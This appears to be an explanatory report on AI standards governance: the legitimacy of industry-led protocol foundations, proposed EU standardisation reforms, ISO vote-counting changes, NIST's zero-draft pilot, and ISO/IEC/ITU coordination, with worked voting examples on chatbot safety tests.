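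Formal bodies could still contribute to safety testing. A report published by NIST lists methods for testing and evaluation among the urgent needs in AI standardisation. If SC 42 adopted a benchmark that institutes and companies had already used, members would have evidence about its cost and accuracy before they voted. But the benchmark might reflect its developers' assumptions, such as which languages to cover or which replies count as harmful, and countries that joined late would have little chance to change those choices.

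### Does quick agreement lack legitimacy?

Critics can object that a few mostly American firms make decisions that affect everyone who deals with an agent. A small shop whose stock an agent orders by mistake has no seat on the technical committee, and neither does a country where no member company has its headquarters. The eight founding members pay for the most influential places.

The foundation's defenders can point out that its procedures are easier to observe than SC 42's. Anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings or read the proposals for MCP, and developers who dislike the result can copy and change the specification under its open licence. SC 42 gives countries equal votes but keeps its ballots and comments private.

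The right to copy the protocol is weak protection once most tools use the official version. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reported that the July 2026 revision moves critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. The eight maintainers may have had good technical reasons, and companies have at least 12 months to adapt. But deciding who must prevent an attack also helps decide who pays when one succeeds, and most of those who will pay had no part in the decision.

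The objection therefore matters much less for a message format than for a rule that shifts responsibility. It also applies to company safety frameworks, where a single firm decides how much risk other people should bear.

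## What changes to the rules have been proposed?

Most proposals for reforming standards bodies aim to produce standards faster or to involve more people. The most far-reaching is a regulation that the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it. The Commission's motive is partly economic. The head of its standards policy unit called the revision a core part of the EU's competitiveness plan, according to EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a summary of a hearing at an EU advisory committee.

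Few of the proposals would change who has the deciding vote. In the hypothetical committee of 30 countries, ranked from the highest ceiling to the lowest, the 23rd country has that vote under SC 42's quarter rule, because a text cannot pass without it. That country accepts only terms and interfaces. A reform that changes neither its vote nor its ceiling may still change whose views the drafters hear, and so what text they write.

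| Change | Step it alters | Effect on the deciding vote |
|---|---|---|
| Publish experts' employers and minutes | Drafting and comments | None directly |
| Pay for participation | Drafting and national positions | Could move it either way |
| Give public-interest groups a vote | Ballot | Matters in close ballots |
| Lower the threshold | Ballot | Moves it to a stricter country |
| Set deadlines | Drafting and comments | Depends on what follows a missed deadline |
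| Offer graded levels in one standard | The text itself | None, but the pivotal member may accept more |
| Write a public draft first | Before the proposal | None directly |

### Employers and minutes

Corporate Europe Observatory wants the EU to publish experts' affiliations and committee minutes, and the Ombudsman has suggested ways to make the procedures more transparent. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions Commission’s lack of transparency* reports that standards bodies do not have to publish the minutes of their meetings with the Commission. The proposed regulation contains new transparency requirements, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology.

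ISO has taken a smaller step. In June 2026 its technical management board approved guidance extending ISO's conflict-of-interest policy to technical committees, according to *第96回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告* (Ohde, 2026), a Japanese official's report on the meeting. Committees will ask participants to declare their interests at the start of every meeting, but representing a stakeholder's interests does not count as a conflict. The declarations will help other committee members more than outsiders, who still have no list of participants' employers.

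Fuller disclosure is practical. IEEE supplies the names and affiliations of balloters, and the ITU's report on New IP named the governments and companies on each side. Neither example shows that disclosure leads to stricter texts. Disclosure would mainly help a chair judge consensus. It could expose false support for a safety test as easily as false opposition.

Published minutes could also keep engineers who disagree with their employers from speaking up. Committees could avoid most of this problem by listing participants and their employers without recording who said what.

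### Paying for participation

CEN and CENELEC (2025) named a lack of awareness and knowledge of the system as one of the biggest barriers to participation. Training addresses this more directly than travel grants do. According to ETUC, AFNOR is using EU funding to prepare training materials for current and future members of JTC 21.

In their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Small Business Standards and two business federations welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small firms. One of the federations, SMEunited, warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could limit small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. If funding were limited in the same way, it would help small firms with the AI Act standards but not with voluntary work such as SC 42's guidance on red teaming.

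Small Business Standards, an EU-funded group that convenes the working group behind EN 18286, is the best evidence that paid participation works. But EN 18286 mostly sets process requirements, so a funded group can lead the drafting of a standard without producing a test or a limit.

Funding can even cause a draft to fail. Suppose 20 of the 30 countries support a process requirement on refusals, six oppose it, and four abstain because they have nobody to assess it. The draft passes with 23% of votes against it. If a grant pays for experts in those four countries, and the experts conclude that the requirement would cost local companies too much, the vote becomes 20 to 10 and the draft fails. Funding could also add votes for a strict test, since a country that imports its chatbots might favour one that foreign developers would pay for.

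Small firms could have a similar effect inside a national committee, since a fixed testing cost takes a larger share of their revenue. Extra supporters may not help much either. If a committee decides by consensus and six developers keep objecting, the country may still abstain after five funded charities join the supporters.

### A vote or an opinion for public-interest groups

Consumer groups and unions could be given votes. If SC 42 counted 20 votes for a draft and seven against, the draft would fail with 26% against. Four more votes in favour from such groups would reduce that share to 23%, and the draft would pass.

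Those four votes would have less effect in CEN, where a draft also has to pass a population test. In the earlier example of a 98% refusal limit that Germany, France and Italy opposed, the draft failed only the population test, so a consumer group's vote could not have saved it, because the group has no population to count. EU law also reserves the final decisions on requested standards for national bodies in the EEA, so legislators would have to change that law first.

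A formal opinion procedure would be easier to introduce. A group could publish its objections to a draft, and the committee would have to answer them before opening the ballot. National bodies could still ignore the objections, so the pivotal member would change its vote only if an opinion persuaded it.

ANEC, the European consumer group, has focused on how the Commission checks the standards. It wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for deciding whether they comply with EU law and fundamental rights, and to replace the consultants who now assess them with a permanent multidisciplinary team. Because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard even if every country voted for it, a stronger check could affect the result more than an opinion addressed to voters.

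The difficulty with giving these groups votes is deciding whom they represent. A national position goes through a committee where competing interests can argue. The groups also may not vote together, because Small Business Standards represents companies that would have to pay for any test the consumer groups supported.

### Lower thresholds and different counts

Lowering the approval threshold would be the most direct way to change which member is pivotal. If SC 42 dropped the quarter rule for safety drafts but kept the two-thirds rule, the pivotal member would be the 20th country, which accepts process requirements. However, this reform might achieve little, because the quarter rule already does not apply to SC 42's Technical Specifications, and the specification on testing is no stricter as a result.

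Lower thresholds also make strict standards easier to undo. Suppose the refusals standard already requires a test, and a company proposes a revision that keeps only the log format. The 18 countries with ceilings of level 1 or 2 support the revision, and the other 12 oppose it. With 40% against, the revision fails under SC 42's present rules but would pass by simple majority. Someone would also have to decide which drafts concerned safety, and a company could describe an ordinary data format as a safety standard to qualify for the lower threshold.

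ISO has already changed how it counts votes on projects that two committees run together. The partner committee's P-members used to count only towards the quarter test, so a draft failed if more than a third of the lead committee's votes were negative, however the partner voted. Ohde reports that in June 2026 the technical management board decided to count the P-members of every committee involved towards both tests, with each country counted once.

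Suppose 18 of the lead committee's 30 members support a test and 12 oppose it, while 18 countries that belong only to the partner committee also support it. Under the old count, the draft would fail with 60% of the lead committee's votes. Under the new count, it would pass by 36 votes to 12. The change would help a weak draft just as much as a strong one. Because the decision is an interpretation of the Directives that ISO and IEC share, it should also cover SC 42's joint work on testing.

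A safety project can fail before drafting starts if too few countries offer experts. At the same meeting, the board considered a proposed safety standard for low-pressure die-casting machines that had too few participating countries. Most board members had supported an exception in an earlier vote by correspondence, but the board refused it, partly because few of the four countries with the main manufacturers (China, Germany, Italy and Japan) had committed experts.

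### Deadlines and outside texts

The Commission wants clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and a cut in average development time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission's evaluation of the current law had pointed out the slow pace, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. JTC 21 has already adopted strict time limits for dealing with comments. EN 18286 took 50 weeks from the start of its enquiry to its citation, which suggests that a two-year saving would have to come mainly from drafting.

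A deadline's effect depends on what happens if the committee misses it. The proposal would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications instead, which give countries that want no requirement a reason to compromise. That could influence the member whose vote decides the outcome more than the deadline itself.

Speeding up standards work can also weaken safety, as when JTC 21 postponed its catalogue of AI risks. ANEC warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. Faveri and colleagues propose a five-phase roadmap for standards bodies, with faster AI standards in the second phase and broader representation in the fifth. Unless the phases overlap, new participants would join after others had written the most urgent standards.

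The Commission would also let other standards organisations contribute and allow wider use of outside specifications under set conditions. Adach expects open-source organisations to benefit significantly. Using outside specifications could change which member is pivotal more than any adjustment to CEN's voting thresholds, because a body with different voters would write the text. A benchmark such as AILuminate might then reach European law sooner. But a specification from a consortium that a few companies control could also replace a stricter text from JTC 21, so the conditions for accepting outside work matter a great deal.

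### Graded levels inside one standard

A committee could also write a basic grade that most countries accept and add stricter grades, or a stricter annex, that companies can choose to meet. In the refusals standard, a bronze grade might require only the shared log format, silver the test, and gold a refusal rate of 98%. All 30 countries could support a standard in which only bronze was compulsory, whereas a compulsory test would get 12 votes.

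IEEE 7001's five levels of transparency and AILuminate's five grades show that drafters can write such scales. There is much less evidence that companies choose the higher grades when nobody requires them to. A hospital that knew enough about chatbots could ask for a silver grade in its contracts without waiting for another ballot.

Governments may also oppose the standard if they expect regulators to make the gold grade compulsory, even though it is formally optional. Grades are also a problem in harmonised standards, because the Commission does not want these to leave arbitrary choices to companies. A law could solve this by naming the grade it requires.

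Optional grades could also weaken a draft that would otherwise have passed. Suppose 24 countries support a compulsory test for children's chatbots and six oppose it. If the standard had an optional silver grade, the six could ask the committee to move the test into it, and a chair who wanted agreement might accept.

### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025, NIST began a pilot project that changes how a proposal is prepared before a committee receives it. NIST collects public comments on a topic, publishes an outline and then a full draft, and revises it after further comments. It then plans to submit the text to a standards body, which will probably change it again. The process addresses complaints NIST often heard that AI standards take too long and that too few kinds of people help write them.

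NIST chose two of the four topics it first offered:

- **Documentation of AI models and datasets.** The first full draft, by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, came out in July 2026. NIST accepted comments until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).
- **Testing and evaluation.** NIST published an outline in July 2025, and a full draft had still not followed a year later.

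The first full draft took 16 months, before any standards body had begun its own work. The process may not be slow overall, because a good draft could save time in committee. Jesse Dunietz, who leads the project, says in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST looks forward to seeing whether the process can speed up and broaden standards work. No text has yet gone far enough to tell whether it can.

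Neither topic is likely to produce a safety test. The draft on documentation lists information that developers should or could publish. The one on testing will offer a general framework in which organisations set their own requirements, and will not focus on specific methods. One topic NIST did not choose came closer to level 3, since it could have covered methods and metrics for evaluating watermarks and other measures that address the risks of synthetic content.

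If the United States took a zero draft to SC 42, the ballots and the pivotal member would stay the same. NIST would gain an advantage by choosing which of the acceptable texts the committee sees first. A draft with a working test could also persuade doubtful countries that the test was practical.

One government then strongly influences the starting text and its scope, even if anyone may comment on the draft. Other countries could reduce this advantage by publishing their own drafts, although a committee with several competing drafts might take longer to agree.

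### ISO, IEC and the ITU after Seoul

ISO, IEC and the ITU have tried to work together on AI without changing how any of them votes. They announced a joint summit in October 2024, according to ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024), and held it in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) forecast more than 300 participants from 65 countries. The ITU later counted about 270 from 49 countries.

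The three organisations issued a Seoul Statement with four commitments, which ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reproduces in full:

1. take account of how AI interacts with people and society when they develop standards
2. deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other
3. strengthen an inclusive community to develop and apply AI standards
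4. work with governments and companies to build skills

The statement does not commit any of them to changing a ballot, publishing comments or writing a safety test. It describes their processes as already inclusive and consensus-based. Its commitment on skills might eventually change votes if it helps countries that now abstain form a position.

Most of the joint work since then has been practical. The partners' shared database of AI standards, launched in July 2025, started with more than 700 standards and reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. It now covers seven organisations, including IEEE and the IETF. Scarabino (2026), in an ITU briefing, also lists joint work on training based on standards and on multimedia authenticity, which concerns whether images and recordings are genuine. ISO, IEC and the ITU also coordinate their work through a list of new projects,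 and ISO (2026) gives the committee and contact person for each one.

These tools help committees notice duplicate work but do not stop it. In July 2026, the ITU's standardisation director announced a new group on identity and trust for AI agents (Onoe, 2026, *AI for Good 2026*), although NIST and the maintainers of MCP were already working on agent identity.

Closer coordination would save small delegations from following the same subject in several places. But if it meant keeping each subject in one organisation, supporters of a blocked safety test could not take it elsewhere, and the pivotal member in the chosen body would in effect decide for all the organisations.
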